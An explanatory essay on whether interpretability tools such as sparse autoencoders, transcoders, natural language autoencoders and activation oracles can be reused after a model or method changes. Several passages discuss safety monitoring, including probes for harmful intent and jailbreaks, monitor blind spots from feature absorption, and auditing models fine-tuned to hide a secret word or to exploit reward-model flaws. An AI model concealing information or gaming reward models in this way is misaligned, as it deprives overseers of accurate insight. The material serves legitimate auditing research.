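Suppose a researcher has a map of the circuit Llama-7B uses to track objects in boxes, and her company switches to Goat-7B. She can test the map with little compute by running the old prompts through Goat with only the map's 72 heads working normally. Accuracy is 73%, against 82% for the whole model, so the map is missing something. She then repeats the search and finds the larger circuit. If the company had switched to Vicuna, where the same heads keep 97% of the whole model's accuracy, she could reasonably have stopped after the first test.

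If the company instead moves to a model trained from scratch, the numbers of the old heads mean nothing:

| What she has | Fine-tuned successor | Separately trained successor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and their altered versions | Reuse | Reuse, after checking that each object is still one token |
| Tests for each role | Reuse | Reuse on newly found heads |
| The algorithm (find the object by its position) | Test again | Test again, with less reason to expect it |
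| The list of 72 heads | Test, then search for more | Trace again |
| The connections between heads | Trace again | Trace again |
| An attribution graph for one prompt | Make again, after testing the transcoders | Make again with new transcoders and labels |

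## What happens to old artifacts when the method is replaced?

A better method than the one behind the first Gemma Scope suite appeared while Gemma 2 was still Google's newest open model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) dates Matryoshka training, which the second suite uses, to December 19, 2024. That was less than five months after the first suite came out and 81 days before Gemma 3. How much value the old SAEs lost depends on which fault the new method fixes and whether that fault matters for the task.

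### Shrinkage

Early SAEs for language models used ReLU with an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the latents' values. Smaller values cost less, so training makes them too small. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and a latent has exactly the right direction, (0.6, 0.8). If the latent's value is f and λ is 2, then

loss = (5 − f)² + 2f

At the correct value, f = 5, the loss is 0 + 10 = 10. The minimum loss is 1 + 8 = 9, at f = 4. The SAE therefore returns (2.4, 3.2), which is a fifth shorter than the real activation. This fault is called shrinkage.

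TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by keeping the k highest scores on each token and dropping the penalty. JumpReLU SAEs usually penalise the number of active latents, which is the same whether a latent's value is 4 or 5, so the penalty doesn't shrink the value. Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by freezing a trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then recalculating only the values to get the best reconstruction. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. Recalculating them closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so TopK probably also learns better directions or picks better latents.

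A penalty on the number of active latents also has a weakness, because it depends only on how often latents are active on average. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens receive the same total penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both contain latents that are active on a large share of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. They added a term based on the square of each frequency, which is 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 for the first pair and 0.19² + 0.01² ≈ 0.036 for the second. This largely removed the overactive latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. McDougall and colleagues used a similar penalty for the second suite and could eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

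### Absorption

A sparsity penalty can also keep a latent from activating on some inputs that fit its meaning. Suppose a model represents "animal" along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for "dog". Text about cats gives the activation (3, 0), and text about dogs gives (3, 4). The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both are active on dogs, with the values 3 and 4.

Training can use one fewer active latent on dogs by giving the "dog" latent the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead. Then 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which covers everything about the dog, including that it is an animal. The "animal" latent must now stay inactive on dogs. An encoder row of (1, −1) does this, because it gives a score of 3 on cats and 3 − 4 = −1 on dogs. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, and L0 on dogs falls from 2 to 1.

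This is called feature absorption. Someone who reads the first latent's top passages will label it "animal" and have no reason to suspect that it misses dogs. A monitor that uses a latent labelled "weapons" could miss one particular weapon for the same reason.

Matryoshka training adds a term to the loss for the error of reconstructing with only the first part of the dictionary. Suppose that part contains the "animal" latent but not the "dog" latent. On text about dogs, it outputs (0, 0) if the "animal" latent is inactive, with a squared error of 25, and (3, 0) if the latent is active, with a squared error of 16. Absorption therefore adds 9 to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if one more active latent would add more than 9. Smith and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign, because a fairly small change to the loss seems to have reduced absorption substantially.

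The table lists the main designs, with the SAE dates from Kantamneni and colleagues:

| Design | Published | Fault it was meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | October 2023 | Single neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| Gated | May 2024 | Shrinkage |
| TopK | June 2024 | Shrinkage, and the search for a penalty that gives the right L0 |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Shrinkage, while letting L0 vary between tokens |
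| BatchTopK | July 2024 | TopK uses the same number of latents on every token |
| Matryoshka | December 2024 | Absorption |
| Transcoders | 2024 | SAEs show what an activation contains but not how an MLP computed it |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 2024–2025 | One concept needs a separate latent in each of many layers |

The methods in the last two rows are less likely to replace old SAEs, because transcoders do a different job. Google DeepMind still recommends residual stream SAEs for steering and for finding features connected to a behaviour.

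### When the model and the method change together

Google changed both between the two Gemma Scope suites. The second suite has a new sparsity penalty, Matryoshka training and many more transcoders, as well as new models to describe. To separate the two effects, the last column of this table considers what could have been reused if Google had kept Gemma 2 and changed only the method:

| Part of the first suite | Reused for Gemma 3? | Reusable for a new method on Gemma 2? |
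|---|---|---|
| Training code | Yes, adapted | Yes, adapted |
| Way of splitting work across chips | Yes for single-layer artifacts, no for multi-layer ones | The same |
| Way of shuffling activations | Yes | Yes |
| Tutorial | Yes, adapted | Yes, adapted |
| Stored activations | No | Yes, for new SAEs |
| SAE weights | No | Perhaps as a starting point |
| Labels | No | Only for latents with a close match |

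The engineering carried over through both changes. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million, and McDougall and colleagues kept that method. Lewis Smith wrote the first tutorial, and McDougall adapted it. Teaching material carries over similarly, since Google DeepMind said that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, would switch its material to the new suite.

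A change of method alone would have been much less disruptive. The team could have reused the 20 PiB of stored activations and compared each new latent with the old ones in the same coordinates. But the labels would still have needed work, since changing even just the random seed can replace many latents.

### Converting an old dictionary

Some faults in a finished SAE are easy to fix. Gao and colleagues took trained ReLU SAEs and changed their activation function to TopK or JumpReLU. At the same sparsity, an SAE trained with a low L1 penalty and then converted sometimes reconstructed better than one trained with a higher penalty. The conversion takes no further training and keeps every latent's index. Making a TopK SAE less sparse after training works less well, because reconstruction gets substantially worse once k is well above the value used in training.

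Shrinkage can also be partly repaired. Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by Wright and Sharkey to train one scaling factor per latent and leave the directions unchanged. In the example above, the L1 penalty lowered the value from 5 to 4, so a factor of 1.25 would correct it. But the same penalty lowers a value of 3 to 2, which needs a factor of 1.5, so a single factor can be right only on average.

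McDougall and colleagues changed the objective itself when they briefly trained a few finished SAEs and transcoders further. The new loss was

loss = (MSE + αβ × KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL

MSE is the reconstruction error. KL measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. If MSE is 0.2 and KL is 0.05, then α is 4, which makes the two terms the same size, so β sets their relative weight. The team based this on a 2025 paper by Karvonen, subtitled "A Short Finetune Is All You Need." The second suite's crosscoders and CLTs were a larger conversion, since they began from single-layer artifacts.

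Smith and colleagues compared fine-tuning existing SAEs with training new ones, though they changed the training data, not the SAE design. Using real conversations, they trained some SAEs from scratch for the Gemma 2 9B chat model and fine-tuned others from Gemma Scope. Both kinds detected harmful requests better than the original Gemma Scope SAEs, with no significant difference between them. Resetting a share of the latents before fine-tuning, in case the old concepts had left no room for new ones, didn't clearly improve detection and could lower interpretability scores. The team warns that its test may have been too noisy to show small differences. Still, the result supports starting from existing SAEs, as Google later did for Gemma 3's chat models.

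Absorption might be harder to undo. In the dog example, the "animal" latent is active only on cats, whose second coordinate is 0. Training adjusts an encoder row using only the tokens on which its latent is active, so the −1 in (1, −1) doesn't change and the latent stays inactive on dogs. Real activations are messier than this example, so some tokens would probably move the row in the right direction. A good test would be to sort a Gemma Scope SAE's latents from most to least frequent, continue training with the Matryoshka loss, and compare the amount of absorption with that in a Matryoshka SAE trained from scratch. The old labels would need checking afterwards, because a successful repair changes when the general latents are active.

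### Do newer designs work better in practice?

Converting or retraining a dictionary is worthwhile only if the new version is more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU to Matryoshka, by training probes on small sets of latents from each. All the SAEs had about 16,000 latents and were for the same layer of the same model, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

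*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, suggests that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. Newer SAE designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but the probes improved little. Someone who already had a Gemma Scope SAE and wanted to classify text therefore had little reason to replace it with a newer one, and may have had a better reason not to use an SAE at all.

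### SAEs against simple probes

In their main experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They compared probes on up to 128 selected latents with five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on test data. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were few or classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

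SAEs had no advantage when the kind of text changed, even though interpretable latents might seem more likely to capture a general concept. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because it is inactive on the French phrase.

The choice of baseline also matters. When the researchers used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, SAE probes beat last-token probes on 19.6% of the datasets in that test. The share dropped to 8.7% after they added a baseline that could also use the whole prompt. They say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared in this way.

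Smith and colleagues tested a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) absent from the training data. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked the model only to repeat it in capitals or list synonyms. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on the test set. Single latents did much worse, and probes on about 20 latents could fit the training data but were distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap.

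The SAE also lost information that the probe needed. When the team trained linear probes on Gemma Scope's reconstructions, AUROC was only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or it may have missed some of them. If the first explanation is right, even a perfect SAE would be a poor tool for detecting harmful intent.

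### Steering and the quality of labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts from Gemma Scope's labels for each of four layers, two in the Gemma 2 2B chat model and two in the 9B one. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. Another model rated the steered answers on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. These ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2, which was zero if any rating was zero.

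| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters | – | 0.615 |

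Choosing latents using examples instead of their labels raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the weakness seems to come from the labels, though counting words did almost as well as the better-chosen latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Using an SAE on the wrong version of the model probably wasn't the main cause. Detection was poor on the 2B chat model, where the team used base-model SAEs, but it was even worse on the 9B model, for which Gemma Scope has chat SAEs.

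Choosing latents better didn't help steering in that test, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that it can. They labelled Gemma Scope latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they checked how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They removed rare tags and any latents that appeared to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents scored close to low-rank adapters but below prompting.

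This result is encouraging for old artifacts, because the SAEs dated from 2024 and only the labels were new. The whole experiment ran within 24 hours on one H100 graphics card for most of the Stack Exchange sites. But the result applies to a selected set of latents, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the whole list. The score for low-rank adapters also came from AxBench, which used different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for every latent, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so the choice of steering strength is unlikely to explain the improvement.

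### Why Google DeepMind changed priorities

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had said its main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study how SAEs work. After the experiments on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Their own result wouldn't have changed their minds by itself, but other groups had found similar problems when using SAEs for probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

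The team reasons that if SAEs were a large advance, it would be easier to find useful tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. They have the same doubt about transcoders and crosscoders, and suspect that the field has invested too much in all three. They planned instead to compare models, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret reasoning models.

The decision didn't end work on SAEs. Google released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025, mentioning the lower priority in its announcement but hoping the suite would still be useful. Smith and colleagues expect SAEs to remain worthwhile for some jobs, and suggest finding much cheaper ways to train acceptable ones. A team that takes this view has more reason to reuse an old dictionary, because it no longer expects a new one to reveal the model's true concepts. Tasks on which SAEs failed can also be reused as tests. SAEBench,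 a collection of tests for SAEs, includes one based on an experiment in which SAEs were worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons.

### Finding things nobody had labelled

Training a probe requires examples of a concept, so researchers must already suspect which concept to look for. SAEs might be more useful when researchers don't yet have one in mind.

While building their dataset, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. They removed such differences before the main test, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE.

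Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, where the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They again noticed it first through an SAE latent, but an ordinary probe would also have led them to it. When they ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. SAEs still have practical advantages in this work, because Neuronpedia already has pages for their latents and an SAE can identify several separate features, whereas a probe gives one combined direction.

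An old suite can still be used for this work because the work studies text, not the model itself. Smith and colleagues suggest using Gemma 2 and its SAEs to look for flaws in a dataset before using that dataset with a larger model.

The case for using SAEs to discover things inside a model rests more on examples such as OpenAI's toxic persona latent, where the team knew that the model was misbehaving but not why. Smith and colleagues are particularly hopeful about SAEs for this kind of debugging. Success at debugging is harder to measure than success at classification, because a fair comparison would require another team to investigate the same misbehaving model for the same amount of time without an SAE.

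### Qwen-Scope's older design

*Qwen-Scope* shows how slowly one method replaces another. In April 2026, almost two years after Gao and colleagues introduced TopK for language models, the Qwen Team released a large suite of TopK SAEs with an L0 of 50 or 100. They also used an extra loss term from Gao and colleagues to prevent dead latents. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents had died in some earlier experiments.

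The team used the suite throughout model development. They used contrasting texts or automatic labels to find latents for steering. In one example, strengthening a latent for classical Chinese made a Qwen3 model continue a modern story in a classical style. They also used descriptions of safety-related latents to generate training data for situations that existing data might miss.

The team also uses the latents in a more unusual way, to produce examples for reinforcement learning. Models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, but too rarely for training to correct it efficiently. The team strengthens latents connected with repetition to cause this failure, then uses the results as examples of what to avoid. The latents don't have to be perfectly interpretable, because the developers can see whether the text repeats. Absorption also matters less, because they need a way to cause the failure,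 not a detector that catches every case.

These examples show that developers still use an older design, but not that SAEs are the best tool for each task. Classifying toxic text, for example, is similar to the tasks on which Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes usually did at least as well as SAEs.

### Methods that would not need activation dictionaries

Parameter decomposition is a proposal for a more complete replacement. It aims to split the model's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler components, with only a few needed for each input. The components are meant to add up to the original weights, so a successful decomposition would explain the computation directly, without a separate transcoder to imitate each MLP. But a successor trained from scratch would still need a new decomposition.

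Another approach is to train the language model itself with most of its weights fixed at zero. Each neuron then has few connections, which researchers can try to trace without first training an SAE or transcoder. This can't replace the artifacts for an existing model, because the weights have to be sparse during training. A developer would also have to train each successor under the same restriction and accept any loss in performance.

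Existing evaluation material would still be usable with either approach. A researcher could use the box-tracking prompts to test a circuit found in the weights, or the Stack Exchange posts to check what a component responds to. Researchers could also compare the new components with the old dictionaries, as long as the model those dictionaries describe remains available.

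## Must natural-language interpreters be rebuilt for each model?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary English, so researchers don't have to relabel thousands of numbered features when the model changes. But the part that writes the descriptions depends on how one model represents things at one layer. An existing NLA usually keeps working after light fine-tuning. Researchers have to train at least a new adapter for a separately trained model, and the descriptions can look convincing even when the transfer has failed.

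### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three Claude models and released others for open models. An NLA has two halves, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text. It runs on a fixed prompt with one placeholder token, and the activation h replaces the vector that would normally represent that token. The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one h came from, followed by an affine map that gives the estimate ĥ. Training has two stages:

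1. Give both halves a supervised start. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised snippets of text, with instructions to describe what a language model would keep track of in order to predict the next words. The team fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. At this point an NLA typically explains 30–40% of the variance.

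2. Train the halves together. The verbalizer describes new activations, and its reward is higher the smaller ‖h − ĥ‖² is. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The Claude NLAs reached 60–80%.

The verbalizer can reduce the reconstruction error without writing readable English. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while explained variance kept rising. Training therefore also penalises the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial style.

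For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs (576 GPU-hours) and raised explained variance from 38% to 71%. Those GPU-hours cover one layer and don't include the supervised training that came first.

Running an NLA also takes far more compute than running an SAE. The verbalizers for the open models write about 130 tokens per activation. A verbalizer with 27 billion parameters therefore uses 2 × (27 × 10⁹) × 130 ≈ 7 × 10¹² FLOP per activation, over a thousand times as much as a 262,000-latent SAE. The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

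Auditors can avoid much of this work by choosing which positions to describe. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) chose positions by their place in the chat's structure. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing them all.

### Reuse on fine-tuned models

NLAs handle changes in activation size better than SAEs do. An NLA rescales every activation to a fixed length, so fine-tuning that only halves the activations doesn't affect it. The same change could push an SAE's scores below their thresholds. If fine-tuning changes the activations' direction, the verbalizer can still describe them incorrectly.

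Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they didn't study it carefully. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested it on four open models. For each one they used 20 fine-tuned versions that conceal a secret word while hinting at it, and applied the original model's NLA unchanged. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

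activation shift = average squared distance between old and new activations / variance of the old activations

A shift of 1 is about as large as the usual spread between unrelated prompts. The table gives the median shift and the average change in explained variance, in percentage points:

| Model | Prompts about the secret: shift | Prompts about the secret: change in explained variance | Neutral prompts: shift | Neutral prompts: change in explained variance |
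|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | +10.1 | 0.09 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | −1.9 | 0.10 | +4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | −4.5 | 0.10 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | −30.9 | 0.18 | −7.5 |

Only Llama, the largest model, had a serious loss. On prompts about the secret, it lost almost as much as the second stage of training had added for Gemma 3 27B. Its activations shifted the most, but it also lost more per unit of shift than the other models. Its NLA had started from a higher score, though, so it still reconstructed activations about as well as Qwen's did before fine-tuning.

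The gains for Qwen are odd, since the NLA never trained on the fine-tuned activations. The scoring may explain them. It divides every error by the original model's variance, so the score rises if fine-tuning makes activations more alike and easier to describe.

The same Qwen NLA failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, much of them code. The light fine-tunes on which it worked all used low-rank adapters, and ordinary chat training falls somewhere in the wide gap between those and Qwen2.5-Coder's further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their NLAs, which they usually build from early post-training snapshots, also seem to work on the pretrained model, but they give no scores.

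Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an auditor would learn the secret, which reconstruction scores don't measure. They used twelve of these fine-tuned models, covering four base models and the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The unchanged NLAs' descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, so an auditor who reads a few dozen descriptions would see it repeatedly.

But these words are common nouns that the original models had already learned, and a fact that appears only in the fine-tuning data could be harder to name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case involving such a fact. A Claude model had been trained to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and it had learned about those flaws from a fictional Oxford study. The NLA sometimes named the study, but the team had built that NLA from the altered model, so its weights already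 contained the information. An NLA built from the unaltered model might have been able to describe the behaviour but not name its source.

Some related interpreters may not need to be rebuilt when a model is fine-tuned. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), oracles recovered biographical facts that researchers had fine-tuned into a model, even though the oracles had never trained on a fine-tuned model's activations.

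### Describing what fine-tuning changed

An auditor with both versions of a model can also subtract the old activation from the new one and give the difference to the verbalizer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered the secret word for most of their models this way, using prompts that never mentioned it. The best positions often came before the user's message, where the activations don't depend on what the user asks.

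The verbalizer had never trained on differences, so the team trained Qwen's NLA further on six of the secret-keeping models, with a bonus for naming the word. On seven other models, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

The method was less useful for finding emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from narrow fine-tuning. An automated auditor used several tools to investigate three misaligned Qwen models, and a grader scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with a method that needs no training. An auditor that could only talk to the models scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions tended to start with the text's genre, such as a blog article, and the auditor mistook these recurring labels for the main finding.

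### One interpreter for several models

An existing interpreter can use a separately trained model's activations only after some translation. Kim and colleagues translated activations for an NLA through their shared space, and Meng and colleagues used a fitted map for their verbalizer of SAE latents. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead designed an interpreter for several models from the start. One language model, the decoder, writes the answers for all of them. Each source model has an adapter, a small network that turns an activation into a series of vectors the decoder can process like words.

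Researchers first train only the adapter, so that it helps the decoder reproduce the text that led to the activation. They then train the adapter and a low-rank addition to the decoder together on about 950,000 questions and answers about short texts. To interpret another model, they can freeze the decoder and its addition and train only a new adapter.

Zhao and colleagues compared the answers with reference answers using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. Higher is better:

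| Interpreter | Qwen3 4B activations | Llama 3.1 8B activations |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself as decoder, fully trained | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3 4B as decoder, fully trained for Llama | – | 0.369 |
| Qwen3 4B as decoder, with only the adapter trained for the new model | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Activation oracle for the same model | 0.234 | 0.362 |
| LatentQA, an earlier question-answering method | 0.327 | 0.370 |

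Training only an adapter therefore reduced Llama's accuracy only slightly and Qwen's not at all. How much training this saves is less clear. In the default design, a new model still requires training about 65% of the trainable parameters, because the adapter has 241 million and the reusable addition has 132 million. Each layer also needs its own adapter, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge could be expensive for a study of many layers.

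One pass through both training stages took 14.3 GPU-hours with a 4-billion-parameter decoder, compared with 33.6 for a 12-billion-parameter model that explains itself. The reduction came from using a smaller decoder and from storing the activations in advance, so that the source model didn't have to stay in memory.

Transfer between families can also fail badly. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a Ministral model to answer questions about Llama's activations without a separate adapter. Its average accuracy on six kinds of factual question was 8%, compared with 64% when Llama interpreted its own activations. The adapter is a likely reason for Zhao and colleagues' better results, but the tests differ too much to show this.

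### Does the interpreter recover only the text?

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls the best-known objection to these interpreters "text inversion". An interpreter may work out which words the model was processing and answer from those, as anyone with the transcript could. Its answer would then reveal nothing about the model's internal state beyond those words.

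Li and colleagues found that common tests can't rule this out. On the six kinds of question, Llama did as well with only the original text as with its activations (64% each). They then trained another model to recover the text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the recovered text. This method scored 82% on countries' currencies, compared with 79% for the interpreter, but did worse on athletes' sports (76% compared with 84%).

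Two models that process the same text will both have activations that carry information about it, so an interpreter that recovers only the text could transfer almost perfectly and still be useless for auditing the new model. Zhao and colleagues' first training stage teaches the interpreter to recover the text, and their questions are about the text, so their scores are weak evidence that the interpreter would reveal a hidden goal.

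The secret-word experiment answers the objection well for NLAs. Torrielli and colleagues gave the same prompt to three versions of each base model, one for each secret word. The descriptions named the version's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and either of the other words at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested verbalizers on activations that no text had produced. They combined the activations for separate words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and used the verbalizers to describe the result. Between 80% and 87% of the descriptions included the word that completes the analogy.

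Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3 8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when given a few NLA descriptions than when given the text itself. Some of the improvement might come from the verbalizer drawing inferences that Qwen doesn't make when asked directly, but a paraphrase of the text wouldn't be enough to explain it.

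NLAs sometimes copy text from their input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a longer context in full, but they expect that copying could become a bigger problem with much more training.

### An accurate reconstruction can come from a false description

Even an interpreter that uses the activation may describe it wrongly. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurate reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a poem" for every activation about contracts and "a contract" for every activation about poems. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it reconstructs each activation with zero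 error.

The supervised start and the penalty on changes of style make such a complete swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French only slightly lowered explained variance. But the NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

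Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every score improved over the first 100 training steps. By step 500, reconstruction had improved further, but the descriptions had become less informative about how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written. They suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with details that help reconstruction more. A team adapting an NLA to a new model therefore shouldn't choose a version by reconstruction alone.

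The tests may need replacing too. Bazzani and Mossing chose the writer's age, period and language because Qwen3 8B represents more about these attributes than it can report. Claude Opus 4.8 is much better at identifying them from the text, so the same questions would be a poor test of whether an NLA can find hidden knowledge in that model.

### Why a failed transfer can go unnoticed

The SAE for the first Gemma 2B scored so badly on the chat version that the failure was obvious. An NLA reused the same way would probably still have written its usual four or five snippets, because its verbalizer is a language model and produces fluent text from almost any input.

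In the earlier example, model B swaps model A's directions for French text and computer code. If an NLA for A receives B's activation for a French sentence, it describes computer code, and the reconstructor turns that description back into the same activation. The description is fluent and allows a perfect reconstruction, but it is wrong. Someone with the French sentence would notice the error, but if the description were that the model suspected it was being tested, they would have no sentence to check it against.

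A real mismatch would rarely be so neat, so the reconstruction score usually gives some warning. But people who read only the descriptions won't see that score, and activation oracles and Zhao and colleagues' interpreter have no reconstructor to produce one. When Zhao and colleagues removed the activation, their fine-tuned decoder still did fairly well on classification questions because it had learned which answers were likely. It did much worse on questions about specific facts, so those questions are a better test of a transfer.

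The interpreter's own knowledge can also hide a failure. Li and colleagues found that when an interpreter knows facts that the target model doesn't, it often supplies them anyway. A larger decoder gave better answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but some of that improvement could come from the decoder's own knowledge. Vague descriptions can hide a failure too. "Formal text with a factual tone" fits so many passages that it would seem correct even if the interpreter had lost all the specific information.

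Building a new interpreter doesn't remove these risks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes fine-tuned oracles that failed, usually with confidence, to name the concept they had been trained on, even though the original oracle could still recover it. A team that replaces its interpreter should keep the old one, run both on the same activations, and examine any concept that only one names.
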